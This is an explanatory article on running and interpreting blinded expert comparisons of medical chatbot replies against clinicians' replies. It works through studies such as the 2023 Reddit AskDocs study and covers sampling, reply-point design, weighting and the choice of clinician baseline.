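# Blinded expert comparison of chatbot and clinician replies in medical dialogue: how to run it and what it shows

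## What is compared, and the study that set the pattern

Blinded expert comparison is a method for testing medical chatbots. Researchers take a patient's message and pair a chatbot's reply with one from a doctor, nurse or therapist. Other professionals then judge the two replies without knowing which is the chatbot's. The method suits medical conversation because many patients' questions have no single right answer that a computer could mark. A good reply also has to be complete, clear and considerate, and judging that takes clinical training.

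*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, set the format that several later teams copied. In one case, someone who had splashed bleach into an eye, leaving it dry and irritated, asked on an internet forum about the risk of going blind. A physician replied in three sentences, saying that it sounded fine, advising them to flush the eye whenever a chemical gets in, and giving the number for Poison Control. The researchers gave the same question to ChatGPT, which wrote three paragraphs on how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, which symptoms call for medical attention and how unlikely blindness was. They labelled the replies "response 1" and "response 2" in random order. Three health professionals read the question and both replies, picked the better one, which was ChatGPT's in all three judgments,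 and scored each reply.

From here on, ChatGPT's text is the model reply, the physician's text is the clinician reply, and the professionals who judge them are raters. The reply point is where researchers cut off the conversation and ask for a reply. In the bleach case, it comes right after the patient's first and only message.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Withholding from raters which reply came from the model and which from the clinician | The rater sees "response 1" and "response 2", and no names |
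| Pairwise judgment | A verdict that one of two replies is better | "Response 2 is better" |
| Tie | A verdict that neither reply is better, in studies that allow it | "Both tell her to rinse the eye; no difference" |
| Five-point rating | A score for a single reply on a scale with five steps | Quality of information: 4, "good" |
| Harm rating | A judgment of how badly a reply could hurt the patient, on its own scale and not relative to the other reply | "Could cause severe harm", even if the other reply is worse still |
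| Worse-than-clinician rate | The share of reply points at which raters judge the model reply worse, under a stated rule for ties and disagreement | The model reply loses the majority vote at 12 of 100 reply points, and ties do not count as losses: 12% |
| Confidence interval | The range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, given that the study saw only a sample | For 12 losses in 100, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 20% |

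Raters are blinded because their opinions about AI can shift their scores without their noticing, according to *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a 2026 checklist for finding bias in studies of this kind. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) found such an effect among lay people in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*. They showed 1,454 lay people replies from the Ayers study with true or false authorship labels. Readers found a reply more empathetic when they believed a physician had written it, whether or not one had.

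### The forum study of 2023

Ayers and colleagues took their questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum that had about 474,000 members at the time. Anyone can post a medical question there, and moderators check the credentials of the professionals who volunteer answers. The researchers could not use messages from a real clinic because ChatGPT did not meet the US privacy rules for health data, and removing identifying details from patients' messages might have changed the questions.

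The team drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with one patient's question and one physician's answer. If a physician had answered twice, the team kept the first answer. On December 22 and 23, 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted the full text of each question into a fresh session and saved the reply. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the results don't show how current systems perform. The study also didn't test conversation, because each exchange had only one patient message and neither the physician nor ChatGPT could ask the patient anything and use the answer.

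The raters were five licensed professionals whose fields included internal medicine, paediatrics, geriatrics, oncology and infectious disease. Three of the five judged each exchange, giving 585 evaluations. Before the rating, the researchers cut giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from the replies. Raters had to choose the better response, with no option of a tie. They then scored "the quality of information provided" from very poor to very good, and "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from not empathetic to very empathetic. The researchers converted both scales to numbers from 1 to 5 and averaged the three raters' scores for each reply. Their results follow, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where they reported them.

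| Measure | Model reply (GPT-3.5) | Physician reply |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, share of 585 evaluations | 78.6% (75.0–81.8) | 21.4% |
| Average quality "good" or better | 78.5% (72.3–84.1) | 22.1% (16.4–28.2) |
| Average quality below "acceptable" | 2.6% (0.5–5.1) | 27.2% (21.0–33.3) |
| Mean quality, 1 to 5 | 4.13 (4.05–4.20) | 3.26 (3.15–3.37) |
| Mean empathy, 1 to 5 | 3.65 (3.55–3.75) | 2.15 (2.03–2.27) |
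| Mean length | 211 words | 52 words |

The interval around 78.6% is about as narrow as 585 independent judgments would give, but each exchange supplied three of them, so it is probably too narrow. The gap is still too wide for chance to explain, though its cause is harder to identify. The model replies were four times as long as the physicians'. Against the longer half of the physicians' replies, the preference for the model fell to 71.4%, and against the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. Length, or the effort that goes with it, therefore accounts for a good part of the result, though not obviously for all of it. *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024) controlled for length across 200 questions about cancer, and its six raters still scored the chatbots higher on quality and empathy.

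The length of the replies may also have undermined the blinding. On the day of publication, James Davenport, a professor of information technology at Bath, commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* that length and style "surely made it obvious in practice" who had written each reply.

That doubt weighs more because all five raters were authors of the paper. Ayers and colleagues list this among their limits and concede that it could have biased the assessments. They list a good deal else:

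- nobody had piloted or validated the quality and empathy scales;
- raters may have mistaken length for empathy;
- no patient judged the replies;
- raters did not check the replies separately for accuracy or invented information, though they could take both into account in the quality score;
- forum questions may not resemble the messages that physicians get from patients they know, many of which concern refills, appointments or test results.

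The physicians' replies need as much scrutiny as the model's. The physicians were unpaid, wrote in public to strangers, and had no patient records to consult. A quarter of their replies were 17 words or shorter. Outperforming such replies is less of an achievement than outperforming a physician who answers her own patient. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, used 2025 questions from the same forum and newer models, and they state that the physicians' posts there are not a benchmark of physician performance.

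A German team has since shown how much the result depends on this. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used the same quality scale and blinding routine as Ayers and colleagues, and also tested GPT-3.5. But their 70 questions came from health professionals who had consulted the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School, where a senior physician approves every answer. All three raters preferred the physicians' replies. Both the questions and the physicians differed from those in the Ayers study, so the reversal has more than one possible cause, but the 78.6% clearly does not apply to ChatGPT against doctors in general.

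### The other side of 78.6%

Raters preferred the model's reply in 78.6% of evaluations and the physician's in the other 21.4%, or about 125 of 585. The second figure is more interesting for safety, but Ayers and colleagues did not measure how much worse the model's reply was in those cases. A forced choice counts the same whether the model's reply was clumsily phrased or missed an emergency. Raters also had to choose when they saw no difference between the replies, so some of the 125 choices may be nearly random, while others may reflect a serious fault.

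In one of the six cases printed in the paper, two of the three raters preferred the physician's reply to the model's. The patient had coughed for three to four weeks and slept badly. The physician suggested a few days of a decongestant and added that a cough that worsens at night could mean mild asthma, in which case an inhaler might be worth trying. The model recommended fluids, a humidifier, cough medicine and a visit to a health care provider if the cough continued. Its reply missed a useful idea but was unlikely to hurt anyone, and its average quality score was higher than the physician's, 4.00 against 3.67.

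The study's closest measure of severity is the bottom of its quality scale. Only five of the 195 model replies (2.6%) averaged below "acceptable", compared with 53 of the physicians' replies. This offers some reassurance, but averaging can hide a warning. If two raters call a reply "good" and the third, who has spotted something dangerous, calls it "very poor", the scores of 4, 4 and 1 average 3, and the reply counts as acceptable. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 average 4, so a reply that one professional thought poor counts as good. The researchers also chose their sample size to detect a ten-point difference in preference, 45% against 55%, and a sample of that size will most likely miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand replies.

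### Preferred, correct and safe

People who cite a comparison like this one may want to know which reply experts prefer, which has fewer errors, or which is less likely to harm the patient. The reply experts prefer may not be the more accurate or the safer one, as one of the printed cases shows. The physician told a patient who had swallowed a toothpick that after two to six hours it had probably reached the intestines, and that a stomachache would be a reason to go to an emergency room. The model reply said that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport, in the Science Media Centre roundup, judged the physician's statement more accurate, but all three raters preferred the model reply and scored it higher on quality, 4.67 against 3.33.

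In another case, a runner had hit their head on a metal bar. The raters gave the physician's list of warning signs a higher quality score than the model's reply, 4.67 against 4.33, but unanimously preferred the model's reply, perhaps because it scored twice as high on empathy. Maria Liakata, who works on language processing at Queen Mary University of London, called the question "Which response is better?" rather vague. These cases support her criticism, since each rater could decide how much kindness should count against precision.

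Correctness therefore needs a separate question. Krichevsky and colleagues asked raters whether they had detected any factually wrong information in each reply. Google researchers divided the judgment more finely in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), where physicians compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to 1,066 consumer health questions with physicians' answers. The raters made nine pairwise judgments per question, with ties allowed. They judged that the model's answer better reflected medical consensus in 72.9% of cases and the physician's in 11.8%. But they also found more inaccurate or irrelevant content in the model's answer in 26.6% of cases, and in the physician's in 14.1%. A single question about which answer was better would have hidden this. The question about inaccurate or irrelevant content still combines two faults, since a long answer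 can lose on padding without containing an error, and the model's answers were long.

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) tested more recent AI systems. Blinded physicians rated every one above their own peers, but the advantage was still much greater in the completeness of the information than in its accuracy.

Safety is even harder to compare, because a comparison can mislead in either direction. The Med-PaLM 2 raters thought that the physician's answer could do more severe harm in 41.8% of cases and the model's in 6.4%, which looks like a large safety advantage for the model. But when physicians rated answers one at a time, on a smaller set of 140 questions, they saw no possible harm in 93.3% of the model's answers and 92.9% of the physicians'. The two results are compatible because one answer can be more harmful than another even when both are nearly harmless. A model reply can also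 be safer than the clinician reply beside it and still be dangerous, and pairwise comparisons won't reveal that danger, however many the model wins.

Raters can assess harm without a clinician reply for comparison. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians scored three models' replies to 30 posts from r/AskDocs for medical accuracy and potential harm, on separate five-point scales, with no clinician replies included. Including clinician replies helps readers judge whether a model's rate of harmful answers is high. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (2025), Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues had physicians review the answers that three senior specialists and a medical version of the model Llama 3 gave to 50 radiation oncology questions. The reviewers scored each answer's quality and separately marked whether it could be harmful if someone acted on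 it. They marked 8 of the model's 50 answers (16%) and 19 of the specialists' 150 (13%) as potentially harmful.

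## Choosing the dialogues and the point where the model replies

Dennstädt's figure of 16% comes from 50 questions about radiation oncology, and another 50 could have produced a different figure. A worse-than-clinician rate likewise describes only one set of dialogues, so readers need to know where the dialogues came from and at which point in each the model had to reply.

### From the inbox to the sample

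Researchers start with a population, meaning all the dialogues the result should apply to, such as every message adult patients sent to one clinic last year. They then need a list to draw from, called a sampling frame, which often omits part of the population. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, invited 60 Chinese oncologists to share text consultations with their patients, and 17 did. These doctors removed identifying details from their own records and could also have left out exchanges that had gone badly. The collection is large, at 4,257 records, but it comes only from doctors who were willing to let colleagues judge them.

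Ayers and colleagues drew exchanges at random, so each had the same chance of selection, and the share of any type of exchange in the sample estimates its share in the whole set. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, took 51 patient messages in chronological order. A fixed order leaves researchers little room to pick the messages they prefer, but the sample then depends on who wrote in those weeks.

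When a dialogue has several patient messages, the model could reply after any of them, so researchers must also choose the reply point. Suppose half of a clinic's dialogues have one reply point and the other half have nine. If researchers draw one reply point from each dialogue, the short dialogues make up half the sample but hold only a tenth of the clinic's reply points. Long dialogues probably involve more complicated cases, so the rate would come out too low. Researchers can avoid this by drawing from a list of all reply points, or by weighting each verdict by the number of reply points in its dialogue.

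Exclusions also change the population of messages being studied. Cao and colleagues compared drafts from three AI systems with one another and did not have the clinicians' own replies rated, but their filters would suit a comparison with clinicians just as well. They kept only exchanges with a single patient message and a single reply. GPT-4.1 then screened out simple administrative requests and questions that required live access to hospital systems. They also dropped messages that depended on attached images or on earlier correspondence the models could not see. Each exclusion is easy to defend, but together they leave the messages that a model can answer from the information it has. The sample therefore omits some messages that clinicians do receive, such as one from a patient who attaches a photo and asks whether this is the rash the doctor warned about. GPT-4.1 also wrote the replies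 in one of the systems under test, so the screening could have removed a kind of message that it misreads before any rater saw it.

### Oversampling the risky cases

If one message in a hundred describes an emergency, a random sample of 200 will contain about two emergencies. Researchers who care about safety therefore often draw more heavily from dialogues where a mistake would matter most. The raw error rate in this risk-enriched sample will usually be higher than the rate in the population, but weighting the dialogues to match the population corrects for this.

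In a hypothetical clinic with 2,000 reply points, a search for terms such as "chest pain" and "bleeding" flags 200 as high-risk. The researchers draw 100 reply points from the flagged group and 100 from the rest. So that the judged reply points represent everything in their group, the researchers weight each one by the size of its group divided by the number judged in that group.

| Group | Reply points at the clinic | Judged | Model reply worse | Weight | Weighted losses |
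|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 200 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 2 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 1,800 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 18 | 90 |
| Both | 2,000 | 200 | 35 (17.5%) | | 150 (7.5%) |

The population rate is the sum of (N_h / N) × p_h over the groups, where N_h is the number of reply points in group h, N is the total and p_h is the model's loss rate in that group. Here the rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%. The raw 17.5% would have overstated the clinic's true rate by a factor of more than two. The paper should also report the 30%, because it is the best estimate of how the model does when the stakes are high.

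Enrichment makes the overall rate less precise. One more loss in the unflagged group would raise the estimate by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for one more in the flagged group.

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, used this kind of weighting at a virtual urgent-care clinic. Their reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, but the same sampling would work in a blinded comparison. The AI and the treating physician agreed on diagnosis and management in 262 of 461 visits and differed in 199. Reviewers judged all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements, and each of those 85 received a weight of 262/85, or 3.08. Without weights, disagreements would have counted for 70% of the results, although they occurred in only 43% of the visits.

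Weighting cannot account for cases that had no chance of being selected. Zeltzer and colleagues started with 1,023 visits and had 461 left after several exclusions, including visits where the AI gave no advice because its confidence was too low. Their weighted figures therefore describe only those 461 visits.

Some collections of dialogues don't represent everyday use. OpenAI built *HealthBench Professional*, a test based on clinicians' chats with ChatGPT, partly by selecting conversations that were difficult for its recent models. Hard examples are about 3.5 times as common in it as in the pool of 15,079 candidates, and about a third of the examples come from physicians who were trying to make the model fail. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but its failure rate is a poor guide to how often clinicians run into them.

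### What the model inherits

In a recorded dialogue, the patient's later messages are mostly answers to the clinician's questions. A doctor who suspects a blood clot asks about swelling and recent travel, and the patient describes both. A model that takes over at that point gets the relevant facts without having to select the questions, along with a strong hint of what the doctor suspected.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's diagnoses improve when it works from a history gathered by a better interviewer. The researchers turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. All seven models scored lower, by 25 to 37 percentage points, when they had to question a simulated patient and order tests themselves than when they read the full case. The researchers then gave all the models the transcripts of the best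 interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, and asked only for a diagnosis. Llama 4 Scout's share of correct or partly correct diagnoses rose from 23.6% to 48.0%. GPT-6 Luna's rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, still far below the 83.9% it reached with the full case.

The interviewer in that experiment was another model, and an automated grader marked the diagnoses, so the figures don't measure how much a doctor's questions would help. They do suggest that a weak interviewer can look about twice as good when another interviewer has already asked the questions.

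A model can also follow the human therapist's way of working in the transcript. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) had three models write the next therapist turn in transcripts of human therapy, then had the same models lead whole sessions with a simulated patient. The models continued a coping-skill exercise when the human therapist had begun one, but they hardly ever started one when leading a session themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra also asked questions about half as often without the human history. Raters who saw only its turns in the human transcripts would have had a poor idea of how it runs a session alone.

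The reply point can also put the model at a disadvantage. The model can ask whether the patient is pregnant, but in a recorded dialogue nobody will answer. The clinician it is compared with may have learned the answer two messages earlier, or on the phone. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, calls tests like this "static", meaning that the model's reply has no effect on what comes next.

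### Three ways to cut a dialogue

The simplest design gives the model only the patient's first message, as in the Ayers study, so neither the model nor the clinician benefits from the other's questions. But first messages are often incomplete. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, describes people who asked for recommendations and only later mentioned that a clinician had already ruled them out. The best reply to such a message may be a question, which raters may undervalue when they compare two finished texts.

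Replacing one turn gives the model the real conversation up to a chosen point, including everything the clinician wrote. This is the fairest way to compare two pieces of text, because both replies answer the same message after the same conversation. It also gives the model more of the clinician's earlier work to build on than any other design does.

Patient-side replay feeds the model all the patient's messages in their original order and replaces the clinician's messages with the model's own replies. This removes the clinician's questions but keeps the patient's answers to them, so those answers may not fit what the model has said. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, call this problem "policy mismatch" and illustrate it with a restaurant search. The original system had asked about price, and the recorded diner replied, "Expensive would be great." The system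 under test asked which part of town the diner preferred, and got the same reply. In their experiments, one booking system met the user's goals in 85.4% of dialogues with recorded user turns and in 91.0% with a simulated user who responded to what the system had said.

An invented case shows how much the design can matter. A woman writes to her clinic that her calf has ached since a run on Sunday, and asks how to stretch it. The doctor asks whether one calf is bigger than the other, whether she has flown recently and whether she takes any medicines. She answers that her left calf is bigger, that she flew from Tokyo on Thursday and that she takes only the contraceptive pill. The doctor tells her to come in that day for a scan, because a swollen calf after a long flight, in someone on the pill, could mean a blood clot. Suppose the model under test tends to give advice and seldom asks questions.

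| Design | What the model sees | Model reply | Clinician reply beside it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message only | The sore calf and the question about stretching | Probably a strain; rest, ice, gentle stretches, and a doctor if it swells | Three questions and no advice | Model reply better |
| One turn replaced | Both her messages, with the doctor's questions between them | Possible clot; get a scan today | Possible clot; get a scan today | Tie |
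| Patient-side replay | Both her messages, with its own advice about a strain between them | Mild swelling is common after a strain; see a doctor if it lasts another week | Possible clot; get a scan today | Model reply worse |

Raters could easily reach the opposite verdict on the first dialogue. Those who consider which reply helps the woman now will choose the model's, while those who consider what the doctor's questions would uncover will choose the doctor's. The tie makes the model look better than it is, because the doctor has nearly named the diagnosis by the time the model replies.

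The loss under replay is harder to interpret. "Only the pill" makes sense as an answer to a question about medicines, but after a paragraph on stretching it could refer to a painkiller, so some of the model's failure comes from the design. But the replay also gave the model details about the swelling and the flight, which this woman might never have mentioned to a chatbot that didn't ask, so a live conversation could have gone better or worse.

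The choice of design should depend on how the tool will be used. First messages suit a tool that answers new enquiries before a clinician has seen them. Replacing a turn suits a tool that drafts replies in the middle of a doctor's correspondence, because the doctor's earlier questions will also be present in real use. None of these designs is enough for a chatbot that patients consult alone, which has to be tested in whole consultations with people or actors who can answer it. Replay takes less effort but only approximates such a test. Researchers who use it should mark every patient message that answers a question the model never asked, and report the rate with and without those messages.

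### Ten moments from therapy

In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) built an animated conversational agent for use under a clinician's supervision. They tested the text of its replies by replacing single turns in German transcripts of real face-to-face sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy. The 45 sessions came from 15 clients and contained 30,565 turns.

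The researchers used GPT-5.2 to find moments in the transcripts when a client showed strong emotion. They discarded those where the therapist's reply had fewer than 30 characters, to exclude small talk and sounds of agreement, which left 320 reply points. Eleven experts, ten of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists and one a graduate student in psychology, each rated the same ten pairs of replies, with two pairs from each of five clients. Each pair contained the therapist's original reply and GPT-5.2's reply, in random order. For each pair, the experts read a summary of the session so far, written by a language model, and up to ten preceding turns. They then scored both replies without being told which was which.

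On a seven-point scale, GPT-5.2 averaged 5.30 overall and the therapists averaged 3.52. The gap was widest for collaboration (how far a reply treated the client as a partner in the work), where GPT-5.2 scored 5.41 and the therapists scored 3.28.

A difference of almost two points is large, but the selection limits what it applies to. GPT-5.2 both selected the emotional moments and wrote the replies, so any moment whose emotion it failed to detect was left out. The 30-character rule, which filtered on the therapist's behaviour, probably raised the therapists' average by removing brief acknowledgements. But it also removed any moment where a therapist told a crying client to take their time and then waited. Therapists do that on purpose, and a test of whether a model can recognise when to say little should include those moments. Across the 320 reply points, GPT-5.2 averaged 84 words and the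 therapists 30.

The 110 paired ratings also cover only ten moments, so they are better evidence of how experts saw those moments than of therapy sessions in general. GPT-5.2's input included the human therapist's earlier turns, which Kamber and colleagues say probably made it perform better than it would in realistic use. They add that therapists' brief remarks and body language come across weakly in writing.

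### Replaying cancer patients' messages

Bai and colleagues used patient-side replay on all 4,257 of their records, from January 2020 to March 2024. In May and June 2024 they gave GPT-4 each patient's messages in the original order, along with the personal and medical details in the record. They started a new conversation for each patient and left out everything the oncologist had written. Before the rating, they cut GPT-4's disclaimers and recommendations to seek professional advice, which helped hide the source but may have removed a useful part of some replies.

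Three oncologists judged the chatbot and clinician replies for completeness, accuracy and safety. Two worked independently, and the third, who had the most experience, helped them settle disagreements. The study separated patient education, such as explaining a test result, from medical decision-making, such as choosing a treatment.

| Judgment by the oncologists | Physicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
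| Patient education (2,364 records): contains an error | 117 (4.95%) | 180 (7.61%) |
| Patient education: could harm the patient | 85 (3.60%) | 115 (4.86%) |
| Decision-making (1,893 records): contains an error | 38 (2.01%) | 59 (3.12%) |
| Decision-making: could harm the patient | 28 (1.48%) | 54 (2.85%) |

The abstract gives 3.12% and 2.01% as the shares of replies that could lead to adverse outcomes, but the detailed results give these as the shares with errors. When patients wanted a decision, 2.85% of GPT-4's replies were potentially harmful, about twice the physicians' 1.48%. The paper reports that this difference is not statistically significant, but a standard chi-square test on its published counts gives a probability below 1% that a gap this large would arise by chance. The same test finds a clear difference in accuracy for patient education, where the paper again reports no significant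 difference.

A panel of 20 cancer patients saw a much bigger difference than the oncologists did. In decision-making, the patients found 93% of the physicians' replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of GPT-4's.

These results come from a model from 2024, and the replay makes it hard to judge even that model. GPT-4 attributed persistent back pain in a patient with a history of breast cancer to muscles and joints, which looks like poor judgment, since a physician would have considered that the cancer had spread. In other cases the model may have lacked the facts. Bai and colleagues point out that existing patients often leave out their treatment history because their doctor already knows it. If such a patient complains of nausea, the oncologist thinks of the chemotherapy, but the model hasn't been told about it and suggests a change of diet.

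### When the clinician knows more

On the Reddit forum, the chatbot and the clinicians had only the post. Clinicians who answer their own patients may also have the medical record, an examination or years of visits. Such information matters a good deal to a model's performance. In *MedClarify* (2026), a Llama model's diagnoses became less accurate when researchers hid one category of information at a time, such as the symptoms, the physical examination or the laboratory results.

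Whether to give the model and the clinician the same information depends on what the study is for. To find out whether a model reasons as well as a clinician, researchers should give it the same record, since otherwise they are partly measuring the effect of having the record. To find out what will happen to patients who use a particular product, they should give the model the information that product will have. A hospital's drafting tool may be able to search the record. A public chatbot usually has only what the patient types, and if that makes its advice on nausea worse, patients will still receive that advice.

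Two of the systems Cao and colleagues tested searched the hospital record and a radiation oncology database, then wrote replies from what they found. Clinicians rated the overall quality of these replies 4.27 and 4.39 on a five-point scale. They rated drafts from the hospital record software's built-in tool, which used a narrower selection of patient information, 2.95. Fuller access probably contributed to the higher scores, though the systems also differed in their models and instructions.

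The raters in that study could open the patient's record too, as they would when answering a message at work. If a reply mentions last week's low potassium, a rater without the record can't tell whether the model looked it up or invented it. In a retrospective study, researchers also have to cut the record off at the moment the patient's message arrived. Otherwise the model may find a later scan result or even the clinician's reply.

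Clinicians know some things that are not in any record, such as how ill the patient looked on Tuesday. When a clinician's reply clearly relies on such knowledge, researchers can mark the reply point and report those cases separately. A study of reasoning could reasonably drop them, but a study of a product should keep them, because its users will send such messages. If the budget allows, running the model both with and without the record is worthwhile. If the model loses to the clinician at 12% of reply points without the record and at 5% with it, access to the record would remove more than half of the losses, and the rest would need another explanation.

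## The clinician's reply as the standard of comparison

Evaluators rated GPT-3.5's replies above those of the volunteer physicians on Reddit but below those of the drug information centre in Hannover. This may be partly because the two groups of clinicians worked differently. In Hannover, a team of physicians and pharmacists drafted each answer, which Krichevsky and colleagues estimate typically took 30 minutes to two hours.

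A finding that a chatbot's replies were worse than the clinician's means little unless readers know who the clinician was, whom they were writing for, how long they had and whether they used AI. Researchers can get the clinician reply in three main ways, and each supports a different claim.

| Clinician reply | Claim it can support | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in real care | How the model compares with what people now get from this service | The clinician may have settled part of the problem by phone |
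| Written for the study, under working conditions | How the model compares with a simulated service that runs under those conditions | No patient is waiting, and the pay and instructions affect what people write |
| Written for the study, with unlimited time | How the model compares with what these experts are capable of | Patients rarely get such replies, and the experts may not use the time |

### Replies that clinicians sent

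The Hannover replies had all gone to the professionals who asked for them. Krichevsky and colleagues compared them with answers from the free version of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, as it stood between May 24 and September 25, 2023. The three raters preferred the physicians' answer in 97.1%, 98.6% and 100% of cases. They also looked for factual errors:

| Rater | Errors found in physicians' answers | Errors found in ChatGPT's answers |
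|---|---|---|
| Resident, 1 year of experience | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Resident, 4 years | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Clinical pharmacologist, 23 years | 17.1% | 55.7% |

Errors were three to eight times as common in the chatbot's answers, and they were also more serious. The physicians' most important mistakes were omissions, such as failing to mention that taking aspirin with the blood thinner tinzaparin raises the risk of bleeding. ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. The raters recognised almost every chatbot answer, so their opinion of chatbots may have influenced their preferences, but the Actrapid answer is factually wrong regardless of their opinion.

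This is good evidence about practice at one hospital. If Hannover had replaced its drug information centre with GPT-3.5 in 2023, its doctors would have received much worse advice. The result is weaker evidence about doctors in general. Krichevsky and colleagues note that smaller clinics often can't afford such a centre, and a doctor without one has to look things up alone, between patients. Nobody in the study wrote under those conditions, so that doctor can't tell from the result whether to consult a chatbot.

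Even a similar service can produce the opposite result. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues that used medication questions clinicians had sent to a regional pharmacology service. Raters judged GPT-3.5's answers at least as good as the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 48 of 49. The raters were neither blinded nor independent, so it's hard to tell whether the Danish physicians wrote weaker answers or the raters were easier on the chatbot.

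A reply taken from real care can also be only part of the care the patient received. "Please call the office" may be a good reply if a nurse answers and asks the right questions, but a rater sees only those four words. Researchers who use such replies should at least check the record for a call or visit soon afterwards.

### Replies written for a study

Sometimes no existing service can supply the clinicians' replies. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, studied community health workers in Rwanda, who have narrow training and treat common problems. The researchers asked 101 of them to record questions about typical patients. They recruited 14 general practitioners (GPs) and six senior nurses to write the replies that a health worker might get if Rwanda had a remote advice service. The GPs had two to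 five years of experience and received about $5.43 per reply. The nurses had at least five years and received $3.80.

Six senior doctors scored replies from GPs and five models on 11 five-point scales. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the raters could not agree, leaving 506. All five models scored higher than the GPs. Gemini-2 Flash, a model since superseded, scored 0.83 points higher than the GPs on average, and between 0.38 and 1.10 points higher on the individual scales.

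The clinicians scored well for leaving out irrelevant material (GPs averaged 4.02 and nurses 3.99) but poorly for avoiding important omissions (3.38 and 3.28). One printed example shows both tendencies. A health worker had taken a distressed woman to a quiet place during a commemoration of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi, and asked what else she could do. The clinician replied that the woman might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini wrote a page and a half of advice on how to calm the woman, what to avoid asking, where to refer her and, because she weighed only 38 kilograms, whether she had enough to eat. The health worker could have used some of that advice immediately, but she would have had to search a long reply to find it.

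The GP did not necessarily know less. A fixed fee per reply rewards brevity, and on the phone the health worker could have asked what to do until the psychiatrist was available. The study supports a claim about the service it simulated, in which fairly junior GPs and senior nurses answer one written question at a time for a fee. The paper's conclusion that models outperform "local experts" is broader than that. The paper also doesn't describe any blinding of the raters, and even blinded raters might have been able to tell a page of headings from a dictated paragraph.

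The 0.83-point gap also doesn't measure an improvement on current practice. The advice service was imaginary, so a health worker's real alternative may be a colleague, a long walk to a clinic or no advice at all. Even a mediocre reply could be better than no advice, or it could do harm and be worse, and a comparison with GPs can't show which.

### Unlimited time

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional has a more demanding human standard, because the physicians had unlimited time and web access to write their replies. These scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals, and 48.1 without that product's additions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the physicians.

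These are not shares of comparisons won. Each of the 525 cases has its own rubric, a list of points that physicians wanted a good reply to cover and faults they wanted it to avoid. A language model checks the reply against the list. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the formula for one case:

score = points earned ÷ all positive points available

A reply loses points for faults, and the overall score is the average across cases. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recommending an urgent scan, 3 for explaining why and 2 for listing the alternatives, and deducts 4 for suggesting a drug the patient is allergic to. A physician who only recommends the scan earns 5 of 10 points, or 50%. A model that covers everything but also suggests the drug earns 10 − 4 = 6 points, or 60%. A blinded rater choosing between the two replies would probably prefer the physician's.

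An average also doesn't show how often each side wins. A score of 59.0 against 43.7 could mean that the model was somewhat better in nearly every case, or that it was far better in most cases and dangerously worse in some. Readers would need the paired scores for each case to tell which.

The scoring also adds some uncertainty. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company that sells a medical AI system, scored two versions of that system on the full test. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both versions three to six points higher than GPT-5.4 did. Giving the system the whole conversation instead of only the user's last message raised its score by about six more points. The 15-point gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians is larger than either effect, so the set-up probably doesn't explain it, although GPT-5.4 may give higher scores to replies in its own style. *InclusionMed* (2026), which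 includes the same test in a wider collection, adjusts the score for length because automated graders can otherwise score long replies higher.

The physicians' task was also unusual, because they were standing in for ChatGPT in conversations with other clinicians. In one type of case that Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe, the user asks what a certain diet is and then asks for a table of permitted foods. A consultant who is excellent at treating patients might have little practice at making such a table.

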